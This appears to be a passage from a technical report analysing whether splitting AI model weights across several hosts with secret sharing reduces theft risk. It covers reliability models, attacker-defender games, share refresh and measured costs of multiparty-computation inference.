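Reliability engineers are familiar with this effect in accidental failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one case in a billion. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects every component, the probability rises to one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times higher. The increase is much larger than in the weights example because these components are much more reliable, and a shared cause accounts for more of the total risk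 when separate failures are rarer.

That 1% is the beta factor, or β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all components. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the model built on it the most common one for such failures. In the weights example, β is *c* divided by 0.30, so the break-even *c* of 0.089 corresponds to a β of about 0.30. The 3-of-3 split therefore resists theft better as long as less than about 30% of the risk at each host comes from events that breach all three.

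That requirement is lenient by the standards of industrial equipment. Engineers can estimate β from a scoring table, such as the one for nuclear power plant control systems in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022). The table grades eight aspects of a system. A system with the worst grade on all eight has a β of 0.3, almost exactly the break-even value in the example, and one with the best grade on all eight has a β of about 0.001.

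These values don't show that the split design passes easily, because they describe accidents. An intelligence service deliberately looks for a flaw that all the hosts share, since it then needs one discovery instead of three. Even for accidents, the evidence is thin. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a single component fails and very little about how often several fail together. Data on *c*, which affects the comparison most, would be similarly scarce.

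The beta factor also assumes that a shared cause opens all three hosts or none, but some events would open only two. Suppose two hosts run the same software and a flaw in it opens both with probability 0.10, while the third host runs different software and falls independently. Each host's overall risk is still 0.30. The probability that all three fall (3-of-3) is then 0.043, against 0.110 when the same event opens all three, so a developer can recover most of the benefit of splitting by making one host really different.

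It is hard to make one host really different from the others. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a data pipeline for a satellite catalogue in which two calculations were supposed to check each other. Both imported the same set of constants, so they could never disagree about the status codes those constants defined. Hosts could have the same problem. Even if one of three hosts has its own operating system and staff, it may load the same cryptographic library as the other two, and a flaw in that library would then affect all three.

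### An attacker of unknown strength

Even if the three hosts share no software, suppliers, employees or anything else, the defender does not know how capable the attacker is, and this uncertainty alone makes the breaches dependent.

Suppose the attacker is strong with probability 0.2 and ordinary otherwise. A strong attacker breaches each weak host with probability 0.9 and the single site with probability 0.4. For an ordinary attacker, these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.025. The average breach probability is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30 for a weak host and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10 for the single site. Given the attacker's strength, the three breaches are independent.

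| Attacker | Single site | 3-of-3 split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (probability 0.8) | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Strong (probability 0.2) | 0.400 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.100 | 0.149 |

Splitting the weights is now riskier than keeping them at the single site, although there is no common-cause event and each host is as secure on average as it was when the chance of losing all three was 0.027. The hosts' failures are now concentrated in cases where the attacker is strong. A defender who learns that one host has fallen should raise the probability of a strong attacker from 0.2 to 0.6, since strong attackers account for 0.18 of the 0.30 chance of a breach. The chance that a second host falls is then 0.60, and after two breaches the chance that the third falls is 0.825. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.60 and 0.825 gives the 0.149 in the table.

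The idea behind this example comes from software engineering. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs for uses such as flight control, where several teams separately write versions of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Engineers hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently.

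Eckhardt and Lee showed that they generally would not. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of that population whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

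The first term on the right is what independence predicts, and the variance is the error in that prediction. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compare the situation to two coins that don't affect each other. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence predicts.

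When the model is applied to weight theft, attackers replace inputs and hosts replace program versions. The attacker-strength example works like the two-coin calculation, but the probabilities are spread much more widely, so assuming independence produces a much larger error. For two of the weak hosts, the probability of a joint breach would be 0.09 if breaches were independent, but it is actually 0.18. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies the model to AI systems that write and test software, gives a general condition for this result. It states that if one hidden difficulty drives two failure rates, and neither rate falls as the difficulty rises, their covariance cannot be negative. A stronger attacker is presumably at least as likely to breach every host, so uncertainty about attacker strength can make joint breaches more likely than independence implies, but not less likely.

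A calculation by Eckhardt and Lee shows how much assuming independence can overstate a design's reliability. They assumed that on about 99% of inputs no version would fail, and that on the rest between 1% and 10% of versions would. Five versions with a majority vote would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen after allowing for the uneven difficulty of the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee made up this distribution because they had no data to estimate a real one, but it did not need to be extreme to produce this gap.

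The voting system also corresponds exactly to a 2-of-3 split, since both fail when at least two of three parts fail. Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority vote makes failure more likely on inputs where more than half the versions fail. The strong attacker in the example has a 0.9 chance of breaching each host, which gives it a 0.972 chance of defeating a 2-of-3 split. Averaged over both kinds of attacker, the chance of defeating the split is 0.243.

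Whether the 3-of-3 split is safer therefore depends on which attacker the developer most needs to stop. In RAND's terms, the ordinary attacker might be a standard operation by a leading cyber power, and the strong one a top-priority operation. If the success rates stay the same but the chance that the attacker is strong is below about 6%, the split is safer overall. The split would be safer against both kinds of attacker if the strong one had a probability above 0.729 of breaching the hardened site.

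### Hosts with different weaknesses

Uncertainty about how strong the hosts are makes their breaches more correlated, but differences between hosts can reduce that correlation. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalised the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and showed that such differences make simultaneous failure less likely. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to security. They argue that simply isolating two defences from each other can at best make their failures independent, while choosing defences with known and opposite weaknesses can in principle make joint failure even less likely than independence would.

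A state might attack two hosts, using network intrusion in half of its operations and recruiting an employee in the other half. Network intrusion breaches host A with probability 0.5 and recruitment does so with probability 0.1, while the figures are reversed for host B. Whichever method the state uses, one host is weak against it and the other is strong, so the chance of breaching both is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Each host's average risk is 0.30, so treating the breaches as independent would overestimate that chance as 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

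The ceiling set by the best-defended host also becomes tighter. Littlewood and Strigini derive a version that takes the better of two defences for each type of attack and then averages over the types. In this example it is 0.10, compared with 0.30 when calculated from each defence's overall average. The tighter ceiling holds even if breaches by the same method are completely dependent.

These formulas were derived for pairs of intrusion detectors, which watch for the same attack at the same moment. A thief stealing from two hosts, however, can change methods between them. A state that used network intrusion against A and recruitment against B would have a 0.5 probability of success at each, or 0.25 for both. That is five times the figure for a state that uses one method throughout, and more than the figure predicted by assuming independence and using the averages. A developer can therefore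 rely on the hosts having opposite weaknesses only against an attacker with few methods, and RAND's list of 38 attack routes suggests that a leading state has many. Each host has to be strong against every method such a state can use, so its risk should be measured against the method most likely to succeed there.

### A whole copy at the training site

Suppose that the training site, which holds a whole copy before the dealer splits the weights, has a theft risk of 0.05 over the period. At *c* = 0.05 the 3-of-3 hosts have a total risk of 0.067. The developer keeps the weights safe only if both the hosts and the training site hold, so if the two risks are independent the total becomes

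1 − (1 − 0.067)(1 − 0.05) = 0.114

This is more than the single site's 0.10. Whether the comparison is fair depends on where the single-site developer trains. If it trains inside the hardened facility, the 0.10 already includes the risk from the training copy, and the split is riskier. If it also trains elsewhere, at a site with the same 0.05 risk, the single-site total rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. The split is then still safer, but its risk is about four fifths of the single site's, up from two thirds.

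If the alternative is to train inside the hardened facility, a risk of about 0.035 from the training copy is enough to cancel the benefit of splitting. Adding hosts does not help here either, because the total risk cannot fall below the risk at the training site. The developer can shorten the exposure by deleting the whole copy as soon as the hosts have their shares, but only if nobody needs it for further training and nobody has already stolen it.

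The independence assumption matters less in this calculation than in the earlier ones. Because the thief needs either the hosts or the training copy, the total risk must lie between the larger of the two risks, 0.067, and their sum, 0.117. Positive dependence would lower the total because the two thefts would coincide more often.

### Layers inside one site

The AND gate inside a single site follows the same arithmetic as the one that joins several hosts. If the eight layers that RAND calls for at SL5 are independent and an attacker gets past each with probability 0.75, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, the figure assumed for the single site. Independent layers can therefore make a site fairly strong even when each layer is rather weak.

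If the developer moves four of the eight layers to a second site and gives each site one share under 2-of-2, a thief still has to get past eight barriers, and the chance of doing so is still 0.10. Splitting the weights doesn't change the risk of theft when the number of barriers stays the same and they are equally good and fully independent. It lowers the risk only if barriers at different hosts fail together less often than barriers in one facility do, or if the developer can afford more barriers in total by spreading them out, which seems unlikely because every host needs its own building and staff.

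The error that Eckhardt and Lee described can also affect estimates for a single site's layers of defence. Suppose an ordinary attacker gets past each layer with probability 0.63 and a strong one with probability 0.89. Their chances of getting past all eight layers are about 0.025 and 0.39, close to the single-site figures in the attacker-strength example. A developer who tested each layer separately against a realistic mix of attackers would find an average of 0.68 per layer and raise it to the eighth power to get 0.047. The true average is about 0.10. Multiplying the test results for separate layers would therefore make the site look twice as safe as it is, and multiplying the risks of separate hosts makes a split look too safe for the same reason.

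Some events bypass every layer at once. If these account for 0.05 of the site's 0.10 breach probability, the eight layers stop about 95% of the remaining attempts. Adding eight more layers of the same quality would lower the total to 0.053. The same addition would lower it to 0.01 if the whole 0.10 came from attackers who passed the layers independently. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend making each successive layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, which is a better use of money than adding another barrier of the same type.

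The events that bypass one facility's defenses usually differ from the common-cause events that compromise several hosts at once. A director with authority over every layer of a single site could hand over the complete weights, but a director with the same authority over one host of a 3-of-3 split could hand over only a share. A flaw in the multiparty computation software could open all three hosts, but a single site does not run that software. Much therefore depends on whether a state would find it easier to turn someone with authority over a whole site or to find a flaw that several hosts share.

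## Models of budgets, attacker effort and time

The probability models took each site's breach risk as given, but a developer partly chooses that risk through how it spends its money. The attacker also has a budget, and both sides act over months or years.

### One budget for one, two or three sites

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled how much an organisation should spend to protect a given set of information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out the model's basic assumptions. The information has a vulnerability *v*, the probability of a breach under present conditions. A breach would cause a loss *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Additional spending *z* lowers the probability of a breach to *s*(*z*, *v*), called the breach function, whose shape shows how productive security spending is.

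According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), the model's best-known result is that spending more than 37% of the expected loss on security is generally uneconomical. That rule does not help here because the comparison fixes the budget in advance, but the breach function is still useful because it converts each site's share of the budget into a risk.

Suppose a site with *x* units of effective spending has a breach probability of 0.9/(1 + *x*). This function and all the figures in this section are illustrative. An undefended site has a breach probability of 0.9. The first unit of spending halves that to 0.45, while the eighth lowers it only from 0.1125 to 0.10.

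With a budget of 8 units, a single site has a 0.10 probability of being breached. If two sites get 4 units each, the probability rises to 0.18 per site, but the thief needs both shares and so succeeds with probability 0.18² = 0.032. With three sites, the probability is about 0.245 per site and 0.015 for breaching all three. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that breaches are independent, and this assumption favours splitting.

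The calculation also leaves out the fixed cost of opening a site. Every host needs a building, guards, administrators and connections to the others before it can spend anything on better-than-average security. Suppose this takes 2 units per site. A single site then has 6 units left and a risk of 0.129. Two sites have 2 units each, and both fall with probability 0.30² = 0.090. Three sites have only two thirds of a unit each, so each falls with probability 0.54 and all three with probability 0.157. Two sites are now better than one, but three are worse. In this example, two sites beat one if the fixed cost is below 2.6 units per site, about a third of the whole budget, and three beat one only if it is below about 1.9.

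The result depends heavily on the shape of the breach function. Under 0.9/(1 + *x*), returns at a single site diminish quickly, so some of the money is better spent at other sites. If each unit of spending instead removed about 24% of the remaining risk, as identical, independent security layers would, a single site with 8 units would again have a risk of 0.10, but splitting would reduce that risk very little.

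| Sites | Diminishing returns, no fixed cost | Diminishing returns, fixed cost of 2 | Steady returns, no fixed cost | Steady returns, fixed cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.100 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.157 | 0.081 | 0.421 |

With steady returns, a fixed cost of about 0.4 units per site, or 5% of the budget, is enough to make two sites worse than one. So the budget argument for splitting depends on there being nothing useful left to buy for a single site. That may be true of a site that already has RAND's eight layers and whose remaining risk comes from events that bypass all of them. It is much less likely for a developer still far from SL5.

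A developer who splits the weights need not divide the money equally. With two sites and 4 units left after fixed costs, giving 3 units to one and 1 to the other yields risks of 0.225 and 0.45. If breaches are independent, the joint risk is then 0.101, compared with 0.090 under an equal split. However, the safer host's risk, which is the maximum risk of theft, falls from 0.30 to 0.225. The unequal split therefore adds about one percentage point of risk if breaches are independent and removes up to seven and a half if they are not, which looks like a good trade to anyone who doubts independence.

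### What another host costs the attacker

The cost of stealing split weights is the sum of the costs of breaching each host, minus whatever the thief can reuse. Suppose a state would spend $100 million to breach one ordinary host. Of that, $70 million buys things that also work on the other hosts, such as exploits for common software, a trained team and knowledge of the protocol, and $30 million is specific to that host. Breaching three hosts then costs $70 million + 3 × $30 million = $160 million, rather than the $300 million it would cost with no reuse. If the hardened site would cost $200 million to breach, the split design is the cheaper target. It would cost more than the hardened site only if the reusable part were below $50 million.

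An additional host deters an attacker only if he would pay the old total but not the new one. In this example, breaching two hosts costs $130 million and breaching three costs $160 million, so the third deters a state willing to spend $150 million but not one willing to spend $200 million. The $1 billion for the operation in Thiergart and colleagues' draft would cover 31 such hosts, or ten if nothing were reusable. A state may also be unwilling to spend all it can afford. If it could train a similar model itself for $200 million, it has little reason to pay more than that to steal one, unless it is in a hurry or cannot get the chips.

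Extra hosts may be more effective against attackers who are limited by something other than money, because each host is another chance to catch them. If each break-in has a 0.2 chance of being discovered before the attacker finishes copying, the attacker gets through one host unnoticed with probability 0.8 and through three with probability 0.51. Discovery is also more useful when the weights are split, because a developer who notices the theft of one share still has time to protect the others, while one who notices that the full weights have been stolen from a single site can do nothing about it. This requires the hosts to tell one another about intrusions promptly, which separate companies may be reluctant to do.

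### Stealing the shares one at a time

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced a model of a patient attacker who takes over hosts one after another, now usually called a mobile adversary. The attacker may control up to a constant fraction of the machines in any one round, but over many rounds may control every machine at some point.

Suppose each of three hosts has a 2% chance of being breached in any month. Over 24 months, the chance that a given host is breached at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁴ = 0.384. If the shares never change, the thief can collect them in any order, and he obtains all three with probability 0.384³ = 0.057.

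Share refresh is the standard defence. The hosts regularly replace their shares with new random shares of the same secret, so that shares from different periods can't be combined. With monthly refresh, the thief has to steal all three shares in the same month. The chance of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, in any month, and about 0.0002 over 24 months. This is about 300 times lower than without refresh, provided the hosts also expel any intruder every month.

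A single site has no equivalent of refresh, because changing passwords and keys does not protect weights that someone has already copied. If refresh worked as well as this calculation suggests, it would be the strongest argument for the split design.

### How hosts replace their shares

The hosts change the shares by adding numbers that sum to zero. In the earlier example, hosts A, B and C hold 17, 88 and 37, which add up to the secret 42 when only the last two digits count. Each pair of hosts agrees on a random number, say 25 for A and B, 60 for B and C, and 13 for C and A. In each pair, the host named first adds the number and the other subtracts it:

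- A now holds 17 + 25 − 13 = 29.
- B now holds 88 − 25 + 60 = 123, or 23.
- C now holds 37 − 60 + 13 = −10, or 90.

The new shares add up to 142, so the secret is still 42, and no host has learned another's share. A thief who has the old 17 and steals the new 23 and 90 gets 130, or 30, from which he learns nothing about the secret. Under Shamir's scheme, the hosts do the same thing with a random polynomial whose constant term is zero.

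A frontier model needs one such number per weight for each pair of hosts, which would mean sending terabytes every month. The hosts can avoid this with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short key into a long stream of numbers that nobody without the key can distinguish from random ones. Each pair agrees on a key of a few dozen bytes, and both hosts expand it locally into the same terabyte-sized stream, so only the keys cross the network. Each host still has to rewrite its whole share, but it does this locally.

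The pseudorandom stream that allows this saving protects the shares only as long as nobody breaks the generator, whereas true random numbers would protect them even against unlimited computing power. The hosts must also choose new keys for each refresh and erase them after use. Otherwise, a thief who copied A's share in January and later found January's refresh keys could update his copy himself. The hosts must erase old shares too, including those in backups, because one forgotten set from each host for the same month is enough to rebuild the model.

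A captured host can also sabotage a refresh. If it adds the wrong stream, the shares no longer represent the right weights, and the model produces nonsense or subtly different output. The hosts can test the model before they delete the old shares, but until then the old and new sets both exist and the thief can steal either.

### Intruders who stay

Ostrovsky and Yung assume that defenders can detect infected sites as fast as the attacker infects new ones, and they consider this reasonable in practice. That is hard to achieve against a state, which may use flaws nobody else knows about and take care to leave few traces. The hosts can avoid relying on detection by rebuilding every machine from clean software each month, but this leaves in place anything the rebuild doesn't reach, such as an implant in a chip's firmware, a machine tampered with before delivery or a recruited administrator.

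An intruder who survives the cleaning can read the new share as soon as the host creates it. He can wait at the first host until he has the second and third shares, so the timing of each breach no longer matters. If every intruder survives, the risk over 24 months returns to 0.057, the same as without refresh. If each monthly cleaning removes an intruder with probability one half, the risk is about 0.001. Even cleaning that fails half the time therefore preserves most of the gain, provided the failures are random. They may not be, because a state that finds one hiding place the cleaning misses can use it at every host.

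The figure of 0.0002 also depends on the breaches happening in random months. A state can instead prepare a way into all three hosts, wait until every route is ready, and use them all in the same month. If it could keep each route in reserve indefinitely, the risk would again be 0.057. But routes expire as manufacturers fix flaws and employees change jobs, so refreshing the shares still makes the theft harder to coordinate. A common-cause event would remove that difficulty by exposing all the current shares at once.

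Copying speed also limits what a thief can take. At a cap of one megabyte per second, he can copy about 2.6 terabytes from a host in 30 days. If a share is larger than that and the hosts expel intruders every month, he leaves with only part of it. Because additive sharing treats every weight separately, he could still use that part, but only with the matching parts of the other two shares from the same month.

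### FlipIt: a game of repeated takeover

Calculations that assume a fixed monthly breach rate ignore how each side responds to the other. If the defender cleans its machines more often, some attackers will give up, and if nobody attacks, the defender can clean them less often. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a whole network. Either can seize it at any time by making a move, which has a cost. The attacker's move might be a break-in and the defender's a reinstallation. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's payoff is the fraction of time it controls the resource minus its average spending on moves.

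In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker the value of 30 days of control. If the defender resets the system every 50 days, an attacker who enters once between resets arrives halfway through on average and gets 25 days of control, which does not cover his cost. Attacking is unprofitable at any interval shorter than 60 days, so a rational attacker drops out. At equilibrium, the player with the higher cost per move has a net payoff of zero.

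van Dijk and colleagues draw the lesson that a defender should assume repeated total compromise, including theft of its keys, and make its own moves as cheap as possible. They see virtual machines, which an operator can rebuild from a clean image with little effort, as very promising for this. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to key rotation and the refreshing of virtual machines.

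Resetting at regular intervals is a good defence only against an attacker who cannot see when the resets happen. Someone who learns when the last reset took place can strike immediately after the next one and keep control almost until the reset after that. Against such an attacker, van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals with an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last reset does not help predict the next. Likewise, hosts that refresh their shares on the first of every month would give a thief who knew the schedule almost a month to copy them.

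### FlipThem: several hosts at once

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources. In its AND model, the attacker controls the system only while controlling every resource. This corresponds to an *n*-of-*n* split with share refresh. In the OR model, one resource is enough, as with whole copies at several sites.

In the AND model, the defender should reset the hosts at different times, and the attacker should usually attack them all at once. Suppose there are three hosts and both players move against each at the same average rate, at random times. If both players always move on all three hosts together, the attacker is in control half the time. If the defender staggers its resets and the attacker still attacks all three at once, the attacker is in control a quarter of the time. If both players move on each host independently, the attacker is in control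 an eighth of the time. Staggering helps the defender because regaining any one host is enough to end the attacker's control.

This advice needs adjusting for shares, because cleaning host A removes the intruder but leaves him with his copy of A's share, which stays valid until all the hosts refresh together. The developer should therefore clean the hosts in turn and refresh all the shares together after each cleaning. In the OR model, the defender should instead reset everything at the same time.

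Laszka and colleagues also computed the attacker's best strategy against two hosts in an example where he knows the defender's general plan but not the reset dates. His net payoff was 0.265 when the defender reset the hosts at exponentially distributed intervals and 0.047 when the intervals were regular. The choice of timetable therefore depends on whether the state can find out when resets happen. When both players repeatedly adjusted to each other, their strategies usually cycled without settling, which Laszka and colleagues take as a sign that the game may have no equilibrium.

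### Threshold FlipThem: when the attacker gives up

Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, in *Threshold FlipThem*, let the attacker win with any *t* of *n* hosts, and they mention multiparty computation as an application. In the version they solve exactly, he takes hosts one at a time at random moments, at an average rate λ, and the defender resets all of them together at an average rate μ. The attacker holds at least *t* hosts for this fraction of the time:

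(λ / (λ + μ))^*t*

The main result concerns the ratio of the attacker's cost per host to the defender's cost per full reset, with each cost measured relative to what control is worth to that player. If the attacker needs *t* hosts and the ratio is above 1/(*t* − 1), the attacker stays away in the only equilibrium. The ratio must exceed 1 when the attacker needs two hosts, one half for three, and one quarter for five. If one host is enough, no ratio is high enough. Below the limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the attacker attacks.

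The total number of hosts does not appear in this limit, though it affects the cost of a reset. Leslie and colleagues think this cost might rise more slowly than the number of hosts for a cloud service, where one command rebuilds every host. Resetting hosts with separate buildings, owners and staff probably brings no such saving. If resetting three hosts costs three times as much as resetting one, the attacker stays away only when breaching a host costs more than one and a half times as much as resetting it. A state that values the weights very highly has low costs relative to its gain, so it is the last attacker to give up.

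When the defender could reset only one host at a time, Leslie and colleagues had to search numerically for the best arrangement. With up to seven hosts and a free choice of threshold, the best arrangement always required the attacker to control every host. The probability models also favour *n*-of-*n* over lower thresholds, but for a different reason.

*Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) gives each host its own costs. Let ρ be the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's at one host. If the attacker needs every host, he keeps playing only while the sum of ρ/(1 + ρ) across the hosts is below 1. The sum is exactly 1 for three hosts with ratios of 0.5, and also for three hosts with ratios of 2, 0.2 and 0.2. One strong host can therefore make up for weak ones, but no host can keep the attacker away by itself, because each term is less than 1.

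A real defender does not know a state's costs. In simulations by Leslie and colleagues, players knew only their own costs and responded to the opponent's average past behaviour. They still reached an equilibrium with activity on every host when one existed, but otherwise their behaviour was unstable. The players could observe how often the opponent had moved, which most victims of espionage cannot do.

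### Copied weights stay copied

All three games reward the attacker for time in control. This suits someone who wants to read a company's email for as long as possible, but a thief who has copied the weights can leave and never come back. Among state-style attacks, van Dijk and colleagues apply their game only to those that seek persistent control "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission", and stealing weights is a one-time mission.

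If the attacker in Threshold FlipThem controls enough hosts 1% of the time, the defender is in control for the other 99%, which is a success under the game's scoring. But the formula for the attacker's share of time in control also gives his chance of taking enough hosts before the next reset, so that chance is 1% too. If resets come once a month on average and copying is quick, the chance that he has stolen the weights after 24 resets is 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 0.21.

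The deterrence results also do not carry over directly. In FlipIt, a reset every 50 days deters an attacker who needs 30 days of control to recover his costs. The same reset will not deter a thief who can copy a terabyte in 12 days and use it for years. He compares the cost of the whole operation with the value of the model and his chance of getting it.

The effect of resets on the thief's workload does carry over. With three hosts and no resets, the thief needs three break-ins. If the developer cleans all the hosts and refreshes the shares as often as the thief breaks in, he will need seven break-ins on average before he holds all three shares at once. If resets are nine times as frequent as break-ins, he will need an average of 111. At a single site, one successful break-in may be enough, however often the developer cleans up, unless the cleaning interrupts the copying.

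Some variants model theft more closely. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) describes FlipLeakage, in which information leaks gradually, depending on the quality of the defence. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) mentions a game with data leakage in which the defender removes only part of the attacker's foothold, as with a persistent implant. Most of the work keeps the original payoff, though. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), for example, adds insiders but still rewards both players for time in control.

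*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models an attacker who is already inside the network and is rewarded for the data he gets out. He chooses a route and a speed, while the defender sets the level of traffic that triggers an alarm on each link. Any alarm on the attacker's route ends the theft. Low alarm levels stop almost all theft but cause so many false alarms that the cost of investigating them can exceed the benefit. When Caulfield increased the amount of data, the attacker kept his speed roughly constant and took up to 350 rounds instead of 40 or 50, but the amount he could expect to get out hardly changed.

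That is encouraging for anyone guarding terabytes of weights, in either design. But Caulfield's attacker gains something from every piece he removes, which fits a single site better than split weights. RAND warns that part of a whole model may already be worth having, whereas part of one share is worthless without the matching parts of the others. Under 3-of-3, the thief must therefore complete three long transfers without being detected at any of the three hosts. If the hosts refresh their shares, the matching parts must also come from the same refresh period.

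## Measured costs of running a model on shares

The budget examples assumed that several hosts could give users the same service as one site. That depends on how well multiparty computation (MPC) performs. Researchers have measured its speed, traffic and price, but mostly on small models and mostly to protect users' data rather than weights.

### How hosts multiply two shared numbers

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Each host can add its own shares without help. To multiply, the hosts use a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product, all in shared form. Someone prepares the triples before any request arrives.

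This example reuses the earlier weight of 42 and input of 5, and again keeps only the last two digits. The triple is 30, 8 and 40, because 30 × 8 = 240.

| | Host A | Host B | Host C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 17 | 88 | 37 | 42 |
| Input | 60 | 21 | 24 | 5 |
| Mask for the weight | 11 | 50 | 69 | 30 |
| Mask for the input | 45 | 2 | 61 | 8 |
| Product of the masks | 73 | 19 | 48 | 40 |

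1. Each host subtracts its share of the weight's mask from its share of the weight. This gives 6, 38 and 68. The hosts exchange these numbers and add them to get 12, which is 42 − 30.
2. They do the same with the input. This gives 15, 19 and 63, which add up to 97, the same as 5 − 8 = −3 when only two digits count.
3. Each host multiplies 12 by its share of the input's mask and 97 by its share of the weight's mask, then adds both results to its share of the product. Host A also adds 12 × 97. The hosts now hold 44, 93 and 73.

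These add up to 210. The last two digits are 10, as they are for 42 × 5. The hosts have seen 12 and 97 but not 42 or 5. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) explain in *FuseFSS* why this is safe: a uniformly random mask makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the secret. The hosts must never use the same mask for two different secrets, because subtracting the masked values would give the difference between the secrets. A weight stays the same between requests, so the hosts can open its masked value once and keep it. After that, only the inputs need new masks, but the hosts have to send a masked version of the whole model across the link once.

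The party that prepares the triples, usually called the dealer, is another target. Anyone who knows the mask 30 and the opened value 12 can add them to get 42. If two hosts use a dealer, a thief can therefore get the weights from both hosts, or from the dealer and either host. This turns a 2-of-2 split into a 2-of-3 split, which did worse than the single site in the illustrative probability models. The dealer is easier to defend than a host, though, because it only has to send data out and can do so on disks. Hosts can also prepare the triples jointly without a dealer, but this takes more computing and more messages.

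In Shamir's scheme, each host multiplies its point on the weight's curve by its point on the input's curve. The products lie on a curve of twice the degree, so about twice as many hosts are needed to determine that curve. Protocols of this kind are secure only if fewer than half the hosts are captured, which means only one when there are three hosts.

### Why activation functions and softmax take longer

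Between multiplications, the network applies activation functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Both require comparisons, and no host can tell from its share whether the secret value is negative. Softmax also needs exponentials and a division, and most implementations first find the largest score to keep the numbers in range. The hosts find it by comparing the scores in pairs and then comparing the winners, so 128 scores take seven stages, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes.

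*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the older one, the hosts convert their shares of a number into shares of its binary digits and work through the digits together, which takes many rounds of messages. In the newer one, function secret sharing, the dealer splits the function itself by giving each host a key that represents half of it. The hosts reveal the masked number, each applies its key to it, and the two outputs are shares of the answer. This takes fewer rounds, but the keys are large and each can be used only once.

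Even ordinary multiplication requires an extra step. MPC represents fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, and each multiplication doubles that number. The hosts must then rescale the result to the original number of digits, which again involves private comparisons. When Ma and colleagues ran GPT-Neo, an open language model with about 1.3 billion parameters, this rescaling took 1.0 of the 5.1 seconds, more than softmax, activation functions and normalisation combined.

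### The newest measurements

The table gives the time for one pass through the network. A language model needs one pass to read the prompt and then another for each token it writes. All these protocols assume passive attackers.

| Source and method | Model and input | Hosts | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Sigma | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 2, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU each | Fast local connection | 10.9 s |
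| Ma and colleagues, FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 2, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU each | Fast local connection | 8.9 s |
| Huang and colleagues, function secret sharing | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 2, one A6000 GPU each | 70 ms round trip, 1 GB/s | 34 s, or 55 s with preparation |
| Huang and colleagues, binary digits | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 2, one A6000 GPU each | 70 ms round trip, 1 GB/s | 186 s, or 187 s with preparation |

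FuseFSS improves on Sigma by replacing its hand-written protocols for individual functions with a compiler that gives every function's protocol the same structure. The gain on LLaMA-7B is modest, and each 64-token pass still uses up 134 GB of one-time keys. Even a 16-token input takes 5.6 seconds, so generating a reply would probably take several seconds per token.

That is still a large improvement over PUMA. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that PUMA, the first system of this kind tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, took about five minutes to generate each token. The two results are not directly comparable because PUMA used three hosts and different hardware.

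More importantly, Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and protect only the user's input. Hiding the weights should add little traffic while the model runs if the hosts open each masked weight only once, but their figures do not show this. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement closer to the split design, in which the owners of several models divide them into additive shares and place the shares with several hosts.

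Adding hosts slows the computation, but perhaps less than expected. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, ran VGG16, an image classifier, with 11 to 63 hosts on ordinary processors. They used packed secret sharing, which puts several secrets on one Shamir curve so that a single message covers them all. With a 40-millisecond round trip and 100 megabits per second, processing one small image took 787 seconds with 11 hosts and 2,269 seconds with 63. The group of 63 tolerates 20 captured hosts, compared with four for the group of 11. However, all 63 hosts ran on 11 servers, so the experiment did not measure the cost of defending 63 separate ones.

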